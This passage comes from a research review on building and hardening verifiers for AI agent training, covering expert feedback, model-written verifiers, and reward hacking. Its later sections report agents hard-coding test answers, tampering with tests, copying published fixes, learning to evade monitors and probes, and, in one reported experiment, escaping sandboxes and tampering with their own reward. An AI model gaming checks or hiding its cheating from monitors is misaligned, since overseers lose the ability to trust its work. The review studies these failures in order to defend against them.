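Dropping whole conversations that ended in failure didn't help much either. This is probably because a rejected stretch contains a lot of good work. If the assistant finds the right file, fixes the bug and then reformats code that nobody asked it to touch, the engineer's complaint about the reformatting counts against the whole round. The table also shows that the method is sensitive to the weight, since a weight of 0.5 did worse than discarding the stretches altogether. Some of the gain at 0.8 may come from choosing the best of several settings.

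Span-KTO did better than plain imitation and reweighting on all five benchmarks. Compared with imitation, it raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% to 59.8%, and on an internal benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. On an instruction-following test, it scored 67.4%, only slightly above reweighting's 67.0%. The team compared the best checkpoint from each method, which may exaggerate the differences a little.

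The model also behaved better on unsolved SWE-bench Verified tasks, where a judge rated it 34.5% higher for efficiency and 26.5% higher for communication than the model trained by plain imitation. It could plausibly have learned this from the engineers' complaints, whereas a test suite scores every failed patch zero.

### Work that looks right

The Qwen team calls users the most faithful verifiers, but users can only react to what they notice. Suppose two of four attempts are correct, one has an obvious fault, and one has a bug that won't appear until next month. If users reject only the attempt with the obvious fault, the one with the hidden bug gets an advantage of +0.5, the same as the correct attempts.

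Appearance can also mislead people whose job is to judge. The Qwen team found that people evaluating web pages tended to prefer impressive ones that didn't work properly, though less so when they used a detailed rubric. In GDPval, prompting GPT-5 to check its work and formatting raised its win rate by 5 points and removed stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. Experts are right to care about such faults, but a policy could learn to improve the formatting while neglecting the figures.

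A reviewer should therefore see the results of any tests and recalculations before giving a verdict. As with the state checks on the airline booking, a person's approval shouldn't overturn a check that has shown the work to be wrong.

### Tuning a cheaper verifier with human verdicts

Experts are too slow and expensive to supply the reward themselves. An hour of expert time for each of the 1,024 attempts in a Nemotron-Cascade 2 training step would cost at least $41,000, about 13 times as much as Sauron with its large model. A hundred experts would need more than ten hours to grade them all. Users' reactions cost little to collect, but they arrive only after people have used the agent, and they cover only the tasks those people gave it.

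A small set of human verdicts is more useful for tuning an automated verifier. Suppose a judge scores memos from 1 to 10, and experts have labelled 100 acceptable memos and 100 unacceptable ones. The developer can then compare possible pass marks. The last two columns show how much of a perfect verifier's training signal each would keep, assuming random errors:

| Pass mark | Acceptable memos passed | Unacceptable memos passed | Signal kept, 1 in 10 acceptable | Signal kept, 1 in 2 acceptable |
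|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 48% | 29% | 53% |
| 7 | 88% | 20% | 46% | 68% |
| 9 | 60% | 4% | 57% | 60% |

A pass mark of 9 is best while most attempts fail, and 7 is better once half of them succeed. But 100 unacceptable memos are barely enough to choose between the two. If a pass mark of 9 actually accepted 10% of unacceptable memos instead of 4%, which is possible given a sample this small, it would keep only 42% of the signal early in training and do worse than 7. It therefore makes sense to use most of the early labels on unacceptable work.

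The same labels can help a developer choose the judge's prompt or the number of votes. For the Qwen team's judge of test suites, taking five votes instead of three helped about as much as adding worked examples. The developer should keep some labels out of this tuning to measure the final version fairly. At least two experts should independently judge each of these held-out attempts, because a verifier that disagrees with one expert may still agree with most others.

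## Having a model write the verifier

Experts can judge attempts at a few hundred tasks, but training uses thousands, and most tasks that developers collect from real use come without a verifier. In *CrossEnv*, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) generated 51,566 candidate tasks from 100 simulated environments. If a person took an hour to write and test a verifier for each one, this would take about 26 years of full-time work. The obvious shortcut is to ask a coding agent to write each verifier.

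### Why asking for a test is not enough

Zhang and colleagues, whose system Veritas writes verifiers automatically, describe three problems with having a coding agent write the verifier. The agent tends to assume that the verifier will have access to everything the agent does, so it writes checks that need evidence the verifier lacks. The task statement also leaves out rules. For example, one airline verifier wrongly set the baggage allowance for silver members to zero because the statement didn't give it. The agent also has no labelled attempts at the task on which to test its verifier. The AI agent that redesigned the Universal Verifier had an easier job, because it could test every change against human labels.

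### What Veritas adds

Veritas is a harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and manages its work. It combines OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with three additions:

- A list of available evidence tells the agent what the verifier will receive, along with the rule that the state outranks the trajectory.
- A library of 19,603 domain rules covers requirements that tasks leave unstated. Most are finance and law criteria from PRBench, while 77 concern airlines and 698 concern banking. The agent searches the library and uses only the rules that apply. Veritas skips this step when the verifier won't receive the trajectory, because the rules are about what an agent said or did.
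- Nine authoring principles take the place of the missing tests. For example, the verifier must fail an attempt that does nothing or only claims success. Each check should use the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong. The agent must always write the file and confirm that it loads.

After the agent finishes writing the verifier, a probe runs it. On command-line tasks, the verifier runs in the task's own environment before anyone has done any work. If it crashes or accepts this untouched state, the agent gets the error message and one chance to write a new version. The new version replaces the old one only if it passes the probe. The probe catches verifiers that crash or are too lenient, but it doesn't catch one that rejects everything.

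One task shows how the principles can help. The agent has to write a program that locates damage on a plate from ultrasonic signals, and the environment contains a placeholder program that always returns the plate's centre. Plain OpenCode wrote a verifier that ran the program only on signals from an undamaged plate. An undamaged plate has no correct damage location, so the verifier could check only that the answer was a point on the plate, and the placeholder passed. Veritas's verifier altered the signals to imitate damage at three known points and required answers within 3 cm of them. The placeholder was 5.7 cm off and failed, while the reference solution passed.

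In the baggage case, an agent using the library found a rule from another airline task, which gives silver members two free bags in economy. It correctly guessed that basic economy would allow one fewer. The policy document would have made the guess unnecessary, so a developer who has the policy should give it to the agent.

### Eight harnesses with one model

Zhang and colleagues compared Veritas with seven other harnesses, all using the same model, GLM-5.2. They used Cohen's kappa to measure each harness's agreement with the official verdicts, on tasks and attempts that had passed their certification gates. They counted a missing verdict as wrong.

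| Harness | τ²-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench | Science tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veritas | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Claude Code | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Codex CLI | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| OpenCode | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Hermes | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| pi | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| Terminus 2 | 0.19 | 0.52 | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Gemini CLI | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

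The harness matters a lot, since the same model's score on τ²-Bench ranges from 0.16 to 0.79 depending on the harness. Veritas's first place is less certain, because it leads the best rival on each benchmark by only 0.03 to 0.08 and most configurations ran only once. Two runs of plain Claude Code on τ²-Bench differed by 0.083. The team also designed the additions using the τ²-Bench and SWE-bench tasks in the table, so the other two columns are the fairer test.

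Removing one addition at a time shows how they depend on one another. These are the results on τ²-Bench:

| Version | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Veritas | 0.79 |
| Without the evidence list | 0.73 |
| Without the rule library | 0.47 |
| Without the authoring principles | 0.25 |
| Plain OpenCode | 0.56 |

Without the principles, the agent did much worse than plain OpenCode despite having more information, because it wrote more checks and rejected more correct attempts. The library's contribution may be specific to this benchmark, since its airline rules come from other τ²-Bench tasks under the same policy. On SWE-bench, removing the evidence list had the largest effect, lowering kappa from 0.74 to 0.58, mainly because attempts without a verdict rose from 15 to 46.

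The additions also work in other harnesses, though less reliably. When the team added them to Codex CLI and Claude Code, scores rose in five of eight combinations of harness and benchmark. The largest gain was for Claude Code on Terminal-Bench, from 0.24 to 0.59, but its score on τ²-Bench fell from 0.73 to 0.69.

### Other models and missing verifiers

The team ran Veritas with three other models and compared it with the harness made by each model's developer. With Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Veritas did better by 0.01 to 0.21 on all four benchmarks.

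With GPT-5.6 Sol, Veritas scored lower than OpenAI's Codex CLI on all three benchmarks with usable results: 0.69 against 0.72 on SWE-bench, 0.28 against 0.31 on Terminal-Bench, and 0.42 against 0.54 on the science tasks. τ²-Bench had no usable result because GPT-5.6 Sol produced no verifiers for the 47 banking tasks with Veritas and only two with Codex CLI. The two systems differ in their underlying coding agent as well as in Veritas's three additions, so these comparisons don't show whether the additions lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's scores.

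Missing verifiers also explain many of the low scores on Terminal-Bench. The harness pi left 67 of 189 attempts without a verdict, which lowered its kappa to 0.05. On the attempts it judged, its kappa was 0.67, the best of any harness. Veritas left only seven attempts without a verdict.

Counting a missing verdict as wrong makes sense for comparing harnesses, but it exaggerates the harm in training. A developer can see that a verifier is missing and drop the task or try again, but a wrong verdict is much harder to notice.

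### Strict generated verifiers and lenient official ones

When Veritas did deliver verifiers for Terminal-Bench, they were far too strict, accepting the reference solution on only 45% of tasks. They rejected the untouched environment on 97% of tasks and rejected 89% of the wrong attempts that the team made by cutting or corrupting the reference solution.

A verifier can be too strict because the model that wrote it guessed the answer. In one task, the agent has to list the positions of certain cysteines, a type of amino acid, in six proteins, and only one exact answer is correct. Qwen Code and Gemini CLI each wrote a verifier that accepted only a guessed answer, so both verifiers rejected the reference solution. Veritas's verifiers checked only the format and whether each position held a cysteine. They judged all seven test attempts correctly, but this result is a little misleading because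 the six wrong attempts had either no answer file or a damaged one. An agent that listed cysteines at random would probably have passed.

Official verifiers are more often too lenient. For 36 of 106 tasks in DeepSWE, the official checks gave full marks to a reference patch with one block of changes removed. This test used only incomplete patches, so it couldn't detect excessive strictness. The team's audit of Agents' Last Exam looked for both faults. Of 158 suspected defects that a second model tried and failed to refute, 91 made the evaluator too lenient and 29 made it too strict. Excessive strictness is probably less common because benchmark authors have a reference solution and quickly notice when their verifier rejects it.

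*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen et al., 2026) found the same strictness in a larger test. (Three of its authors also worked on Veritas.) In the study, 19 models wrote verifiers for 222 tasks, and the verifiers were then run on 4,993 hidden attempts. Depending on the model, the verifiers accepted 21–70% of correct attempts and rejected 79–96% of wrong ones. Those written by the best model, GPT-6 Astra, accepted 67% of correct attempts and rejected 95% of wrong ones. On average, verifiers accepted 79% of correct attempts on simple tool-calling tasks, but only 40% on code and 28% on tasks that change an environment's state.

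Verifiers that rejected every attempt at their task accounted for 88–96% of false rejections in the records that Yin and colleagues could analyse by task. GPT-6 Astra wrote such a verifier for about a third of the tasks.

The agents tested their verifiers, but the tests missed these faults. For a bug in matplotlib, two verifiers rejected any patch that changed the folder containing the code for 3D plots. All the correct patches in the hidden set changed that folder, but the agents' own test patches changed files elsewhere. In a banking task, the verifier's list of permitted tools left out a harmless look-up, so the verifier rejected all nine correct attempts. The agent never got a correct attempt to pass while writing this verifier, and it admitted this but submitted the verifier anyway.

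Setting GPT-6 Astra to high reasoning effort changed its overall score by about one point or less, and the model more often used up its 20 permitted runs of the environment.

### What these errors do in training

A generated verifier makes the same mistake every time it judges the same kind of attempt, so the errors don't average out. Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a task. Two are correct and take the form that the verifier's author expected, and two are correct in another form. Two take a shortcut that skips part of the work, and two are plainly wrong. These are the advantages under four verifiers:

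| Verifier | Expected form | Other correct form | Shortcut | Plainly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +0.94 | +0.94 | −0.94 | −0.94 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects the other form | +1.62 | −0.54 | −0.54 | −0.54 |
| Accepts the shortcut | +0.54 | +0.54 | +0.54 | −1.62 |

A verifier that rejects everything wastes compute but teaches the policy nothing false. One that accepts only the expected form makes the policy less flexible but still rewards correct work. A lenient verifier does the most damage because it teaches the policy to skip part of the task. The strictness of generated verifiers is therefore safer than leniency, provided that enough tasks still give a useful signal. However, strictness probably removes a larger share of the long tasks than of the simple ones, because generated verifiers reject correct work most often when they have to judge code or an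 environment's state.

A developer can catch most verifiers that reject everything by testing them on a correct attempt. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report on training agents to operate desktop software, describes a way to do this without a human author. One agent builds each task along with an initial state and a completed state. Another writes the verifier from the task description, without seeing how the first agent completed the task. The verifier has to reject the initial state and accept the completed one.

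The system then tests the verifier on a near-miss and on a different correct result. If the verifier misjudges either one, the system repairs the task or the verifier and repeats all the checks.

### Taking answers from the set-up scripts

A model can write a better verifier if it knows facts that the agent has to discover. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) takes these facts from the scripts that set up each environment. It uses models to build more than 12,000 tasks in 200 programs, including medical imaging and accounting software.

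In one task, an agent must find the total flight time of an operator called SkyHigh Surveyors in October 2023. The set-up script creates two matching flights, of 45 and 90 minutes, along with other flights meant to mislead the agent. A separate coding agent reads the script and records that the answer is 135 minutes, with anything from 133 to 137 acceptable. The agent attempting the task never sees this record.

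A model that can read screenshots then uses the note to write a checklist, such as finding the operator's flights, selecting those in October and saving the correct total. It scores a trajectory $\tau$ as

$$V(\tau) = \sum_i w_i \cdot \text{VLM}(\tau, c_i, I)$$

where $c_i$ is an item on the checklist, $w_i$ is its weight and $I$ is the information from the scripts. The VLM term is 1 if the model judges that the agent completed the item and 0 otherwise. A separate integrity check sets the whole score to zero if the agent bypassed the software or invented its results.

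On 60 attempts, the checklist verifier agreed with people 93.3% of the time. A model that gave a single verdict without the checklist agreed 81.7% of the time, and model-written programs that inspected the final state agreed only 43.3% of the time, mostly because they couldn't read the files correctly. The sample is small. The agent in the test also had a pass rate of about 23%, so a verifier that rejected everything would probably agree with people more than three-quarters of the time.

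The result for programs shows that a program is a poor verifier if nobody has confirmed that it can read a correct result. This is consistent with the case for checking the final state.

This method needs an environment built from known data, and it depends on copying the facts correctly. One astronomy task gives a planet's expected radius as 1.79 times Jupiter's, but the formula and numbers in the same note give about 1.84. A strict judge could therefore reject a correct calculation. The integrity check can also be too harsh. It flagged 21 high-scoring attempts among about 3,000, and Aggarwal and colleagues considered 15 of the flags justified. In one of their examples, the agent mistyped a number in a statistics program but reported the correct result, which the program had never displayed. The attempt got a score of zero.

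### Deriving the rules from a reference run

CrossEnv starts by completing the task itself. Its tasks combine several simulated services. For example, an agent might book a flight and a hotel, then reserve a restaurant that suits the arrival time and the hotel's location. Yu and colleagues create the verifier in five steps:

1. The system chooses the records for the task and makes them consistent, so that a hotel has the same address in every service.
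2. It plans a sequence of actions, carries them out and records the results. If something fails, it revises the data or the plan.
3. It writes rules from the task's objective and the recorded results. These check what the tools returned, what changed and whether the services agree.
4. It tests the rules on attempts with a missing step or a wrong value. It also resets the services and repeats the reference run, which has to pass.
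5. An agent attempts the task five times. The system keeps the task if at least two attempts pass every rule.

The last two steps remove verifiers that reject everything, but the requirement for two passes also removes many hard tasks. If the agent solves a task 10% of the time and the rules are accurate, the task has an 8% chance of being kept. At a success rate of 50%, the chance is 81%.

The same filter tends to keep tasks with lenient rules. If the agent never completes a task properly but the rules accept 40% of its attempts, the task has a 66% chance of passing the filter. People would need to review some of the accepted attempts to find such cases.

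The rules can also include accidental details of the reference run, such as its choice of restaurant when several would do. In a sample of 100 tasks, every reference run passed. On parts of the sample, skipping a required operation lowered the score, but changing the order of look-ups did not. These tests don't show whether the rules accept a different correct outcome.

For training, Yu and colleagues turn the checks into a reward with partial credit:

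$$R = 0.85(P_T - P_0) - 0.20(V_T - V_0) - 0.01\,n + 0.10\,F + 0.05\,F D e$$

$P$ is the weighted share of checks that pass, and $V$ is the weighted share of constraints that the agent has violated. The subscripts $0$ and $T$ mark the start and the end. $n$ is the number of invalid actions. $F$ is 1 if the agent passes all the checks and gives a valid answer, $D$ is 1 if it follows the rules for finding tools, and $e$ measures efficiency from 0 to 1. Subtracting $P_0$ means an agent gets no credit for checks that passed before it started. If 20% of the checks pass at the start and 70% at the end, with no violations or invalid actions, the reward is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425.

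Yu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate 800 reference runs, then trained it further with this reward on 2,154 tasks. The model improved from 1.7% to 10.8% on a shopping benchmark and from 14.4% to 23.6% on Claw-Eval, but only from 11.5% to 12.3% on τ²-Bench. Model-written rules can therefore provide a useful reward, at least in simulated services that the developer controls.

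### Whether better agreement means better training

Zhang and colleagues have not tested whether verifiers with higher agreement train better agents, and leave that to future work. The CrossEnv results don't settle the question either, because Yu and colleagues didn't train the same model on the same tasks with verifiers of different quality. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a small model only to imitate successful attempts, which raised its pass rate from 1.6% to 4.4%.

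*VeriCUA* (2026) reports two training runs for agents that operate graphical interfaces. In both runs, a judge supplied the reward by scoring attempts directly, and the only difference was whether the judge had been trained for the job. The trained judge agreed with executable checks 81.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the untrained one, and its agreement was higher in both halves of training. This suggests that a judge's advantage in agreement can last while the policy changes, but these figures don't measure how well the agents learned.

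In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), higher agreement (F1) often went with better training results, but there were exceptions. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.37 on HealthBench after training with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and 0.46 after training with Grok 4.20, although GPT-OSS-20B had the higher F1. Another judge had an F1 of about 0.76 but left the model it trained worse than before.

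*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, explains how a verifier can agree with people without improving the policy trained with it. The verifier may match people's judgments on ordinary attempts but fail on the unusual ones that training makes more common. The survey also finds that researchers rarely report both agreement and policy improvement for the same verifier.

The missing experiment would test whether ranking harnesses by kappa matches the ranking of the agents trained with their verifiers. Researchers would have several harnesses write new verifiers for tasks that already have trustworthy official ones, then train a copy of the same policy with each set. They would rank the trained agents using independent checks on new tasks.

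## Keeping the verifier reliable as the trained agent learns to exploit it

If the verifier reliably accepts a kind of failure, training makes that failure more frequent, as with the cancellations that omitted the refund. Even a way of cheating that is very rare at first can become common.

Suppose an agent solves a task honestly in 10% of its attempts, cheats in 0.1% and simply fails in the rest. The verifier accepts 90% of honest solutions, every cheat and no ordinary failure. In a simple model of training, the share of each kind of attempt grows in proportion to $e^{as}$, where $a$ is how often the verifier accepts that kind and $s$ is the amount of training so far:

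| Training $s$ | Honest solutions | Cheats | Ordinary failures | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 89.6% | 1.5% | 8.9% | 14% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 96% |
| 50 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The verifier is the same in every row. Real training is messier, and training with GRPO may never reach the last row because GRPO stops learning from a task once every attempt passes. Even so, the verifier's false acceptance rate can rise from 0.1% to 96% while almost all attempts are still honest.

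Cheating spreads fastest on tasks that the agent can rarely solve. If honest solutions also started at 0.1%, cheats would make up 71% of attempts at $s = 10$. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports this pattern in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the tests. Every training run ended in cheating when the untrained model could solve 20% of the problems, compared with 60% of runs when it could solve 49%.

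A rising reward doesn't show whether honest work or cheating is growing. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes this precise for an idealized training process without sampling noise. If $P$ is the probability that the verifier accepts an attempt and $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, then

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = \lVert \nabla_\theta P \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

so acceptance can never fall. But the share of accepted attempts that are cheats can go up, go down or stay the same.

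Searching longer also finds more verifier errors. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an attacker looked for incorrect patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. It found one for 18.4% of the sampled tasks with a single attempt and for 28.5% with repeated attempts.

### Visible and hidden tests for long coding projects

Selecting work by its score can favour cheating even if nobody trains the model. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, had agents write 30 programs from specifications, ranging from a small parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run a set of visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

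$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

In the clearest case of cheating, an agent that was supposed to write a C compiler stored the answers to the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests, and reinforcement learning would have rewarded it for the same reason.

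Deliberate cheating of this kind was rare. More often, the agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking. That seems too broad, since an honest programmer who couldn't make the features work together would produce the same gap.

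When Zhao and colleagues also showed the agents tests that combined features, the gap for the database program shrank from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the compiler grew by 25 points. A developer should therefore keep some tests out of training. If the reward rises but the score on those tests doesn't, something is wrong with the reward.

### Four kinds of weakness

Most ways of cheating a verifier depend on at least one of these weaknesses:

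- The agent and the verifier share a workspace, so the agent can change the tests or the software that runs them.
- The agent can reach the answer, for example in a project's history or on the internet.
- The verifier trusts something that the agent can alter, such as a log or a timing measurement.
- A check is missing. For example, the verifier may confirm that a report exists but not that its figures are right.

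These weaknesses are common. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks. (This is a different Zeng from the ones behind Dockerless and *Multi-step SWE*.) Three leading models were told to cheat but couldn't see the verifier's code. On 409 tasks (22%), at least one of them succeeded. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the figure was 47 of 89. Many tasks had several unrelated weaknesses, so fixing one would leave the others open.

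### Grading in a separate place

The simplest defence against a shared workspace is to grade the work somewhere the agent has never been. Zeng and colleagues automate this in four steps:

1. Run the reference solution in a disposable copy of the environment, and use the files it changed to list the outputs that the verifier needs.
2. Build a clean sandbox that contains the verifier and its own copy of the software.
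3. After each attempt, copy only the listed outputs into the sandbox and grade them there.
4. Check that a model can still solve the task under the new arrangement.

For the airline booking, this would mean exporting the bookings and refunds and comparing them on a machine that the agent can't access.

Running the verifier in a separate sandbox protects its files but doesn't make up for missing checks. A risk also remains when the verifier has to run the agent's code, as in most software tasks, because that code enters the sandbox with the other outputs. If the list of outputs to copy is too broad, the agent's versions of the tests may be copied too.

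### Attack, repair and replay

To find the remaining weaknesses, Zeng and colleagues set one model to attack the verifier and another to repair it:

1. The attacker reads the verifier's code and gets up to three tries at earning full reward without doing the task.
2. A judge checks whether a successful try was really a cheat, since the attacker sometimes solves the task properly.
3. The fixer changes the verifier, the agent's environment or the list of outputs to copy.
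4. A reviewer checks that the change doesn't weaken the verifier or alter the task. The system then replays a collection of known legitimate solutions, all of which have to pass. Finally, a model that sees only the task's instructions has to solve the task from scratch.
5. If the repair passes, the attacker starts again on the new version. The loop runs for up to 15 rounds.

The replay is needed because repairs often go wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the reference patch.

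Zeng and colleagues ran the loop on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks with the small model GPT-5.6 Luna. They then had stronger models attack the results. These are the success rates per attempt for Claude Opus 5, in per cent:

| | Original | After separation | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the task honestly | 93.1 | 94.4 | 91.2 |
| Cheating without help | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
| Cheating with a list of known tricks | 95.4 | 18.3 | 5.2 |
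| Cheating with the verifier's code | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |

A weaker model can protect a verifier against a stronger model to a useful degree, for only about $1.45 per task and with little harm to honest solving. But an attacker that can read the verifier still succeeds in 63.1% of attempts.

A policy in training normally can't read the verifier, but it gets thousands of verdicts and can learn from them what the verifier accepts. Its ability to cheat is therefore probably between the 12.1% and the 63.1%. The rate per task matters more for training than the rate per attempt, because an update can reinforce a cheat that succeeds only once. Even without help, Opus 5 cheated successfully on 17.6% of the repaired tasks in at least one of three attempts, and a training run makes far more than three. But these attackers were instructed to cheat, so the rates show what is possible, not how often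 an ordinary agent would cheat.

The team also tested what each part of the method contributes. These are again Opus 5's success rates per attempt:

| Version | Honest solving | Cheating with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.2 | 63.1 |
| Attacker can't read the verifier during hardening | 93.8 | 91.2 |
| No separation | 91.2 | 92.8 |
| Up to 15 attacks, then a single repair | 93.8 | 83.3 |
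| No checks on the repairs | 71.2 | 57.5 |

The last row has the least cheating, but the verifier has become so strict that it rejects much more honest work. The replay alone doesn't prevent this. In an image-classification task, the repaired verifier accepted all 11 known solutions, but the model that solved the task from scratch used a file missing from the new list of outputs. The fixer then added the file to the list.

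The repairs worked less well on SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks. Opus 5 cheated without help in 90.1% of attempts before the repairs and 35.1% after. This is a concern because training sets contain many generated tasks. Zeng and colleagues did not use their loop during training, so nobody yet knows how much it would improve a trained agent.

### Reviewing how the agent got its result

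Separation and repair can't catch an agent that finds the published fix and submits it. The copying is visible only in the trajectory, as it was when an agent copied risk reports from the answer file.

The Qwen team studied this while training a model on bug fixes, as *The Verification Horizon* reports. They had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and blocked the internet where tasks didn't need it. Attempts that tampered with the evaluation software then passed 41.5% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. But attempts that retrieved a solution passed 72.3% of the time. Only 4.3% of attempts did this, yet the reward favoured it. (Agents may tamper more often when a task is hard, so the lower pass rate doesn't prove that tampering never pays.)

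The team therefore added a monitor that records the agent's commands, network access and file edits in each trajectory and compares them with a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original pull request. A match leads to a penalty. After each stretch of training, an agentic reviewer reads a sample of recent attempts, giving priority to those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. If the reviewer keeps finding a new shortcut, the team adds it to the list.

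These are the results averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, as percentages of all attempts:

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests and triggers the monitor ("hacked") | 28.57 | 0.56 |
| Passes the tests without triggering it ("clean") | 40.22 | 60.53 |
| Passes the tests, total | 68.79 | 61.09 |

A solution counts as "clean" if it doesn't trigger the monitor, even if it uses a shortcut that the monitor doesn't recognize, and training penalized the policy for triggering the monitor. The total fell by almost eight points, which suggests that the improvement is at least partly real, because a policy that had only learned to hide its shortcuts would probably have kept passing as many tests as before. But it's impossible to tell from the figures how many of the clean solutions are honest.

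*No Free Checker* recommends scoring attempts with both the verifier used in training and several verifiers the policy has never encountered. A policy that has improved should do well on both. This check is useful but imperfect, because different judges can have the same weaknesses. When Wong and colleagues' model learned to fool one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges the model had never trained against fell by 30% to 34%.

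### Whether penalties teach the agent to hide

A monitor that penalizes cheating can also teach the agent to cheat less visibly. Suppose two of eight attempts cheat successfully and the other six fail honestly. The monitor catches one cheat and misses the other. The advantages depend on what happens to the one it catches:

| Treatment of the caught cheat | Caught cheat | Missed cheat | Each honest failure |
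|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | +1.62 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| Reward of 0 | −0.35 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| Reward of −1 | −1.87 | +1.87 | 0 |
| Dropped from the group | none | +2.27 | −0.38 |

In every case, the monitor makes the cheat it misses more attractive than before. The negative reward also creates the largest difference between the cheat the monitor detects and the one it misses.

Wong and colleagues used two kinds of monitor on their programming tasks: a language model that read the answers, and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity. With a simple penalty for detected cheating, the policy still learned to cheat in most runs. It got past the language model partly by making its cheating look legitimate. For example, the share of cheating answers with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%. With the probe, the policy first found cheats that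 the probe already missed, then changed its internal activity so that the probe missed more.

A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how accurate it stayed during training. Four language models used as monitors did about equally well on a fixed test set, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. A simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time worked better than the real ones. Its mistakes were random, so the policy had no pattern to exploit, and a cheat earned 0.8 points on average, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

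Stronger penalties reduced cheating but encouraged the policy to evade the monitor. At the strongest penalty, 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers. When the monitor was a probe that read the policy's internal activity, dropping the caught attempts instead of penalizing them stopped the policy from changing that activity to evade the probe, although it could still use cheats that the probe had always missed. Dropping attempts did not help when the monitor was a language model.

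There is also evidence that penalties can work. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), penalties held the cheating rate below 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model and preserved its honest performance. The experimenters had a true record of which attempts involved cheating, which developers normally don't have. Wong and colleagues got good results on two other tasks after making their monitor more sensitive, using a stronger language model and replacing some hard problems with easier ones. On a biography-writing task, these changes lowered the rate of made-up facts by 86 points compared with no monitor, while the simple version had no effect.

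The two sets of results are compatible. Penalties work when the monitor catches nearly all cheating or misses it at random, and they backfire when the policy can find a kind of cheating the monitor consistently misses. Wong and colleagues used a single small model that didn't reason in writing before it answered, so their study can't show whether a larger model would learn to write reasoning that hides its intentions. They cite earlier work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which penalizing suspicious reasoning had this effect.

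It seems wise to keep at least one monitor out of the reward. Developers can then use its warnings to find environments that need repair without rewarding the policy for avoiding those warnings.

### What flawed rewards teach beyond the task

An agent that learns to cheat in one environment can carry the habit into others. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on its model Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had started to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, because some other environments did mention one. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty.

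By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It froze all changes for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10% of its environments, including broken tasks and exploitable rewards. Automated monitors had correctly flagged some environments, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

The company then trained a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable, to see what a model learns from such environments. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to succeed at its task. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly in the cybersecurity simulations.

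This is good evidence that exploitable rewards can cause serious misbehaviour in unrelated situations. But the experiment used only environments with known flaws, so it doesn't show how much harm results when a small share of the environments in an ordinary training run are flawed. The question matters in practice because Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during safety tests in 2026. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed but doesn't consider them the only cause. OpenAI had similar incidents, and Fortune (2026) reports that both companies named their training environments as one source of the problem. Anthropic later said its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

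A model may also learn a general tendency to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures this tendency by training two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learns that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learns the reverse. If the first copy then favors finishing the task over honesty more than the second does, the model is following the grader.

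They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run without safety training. In one test, the model could finish a task only by breaking an explicit promise:

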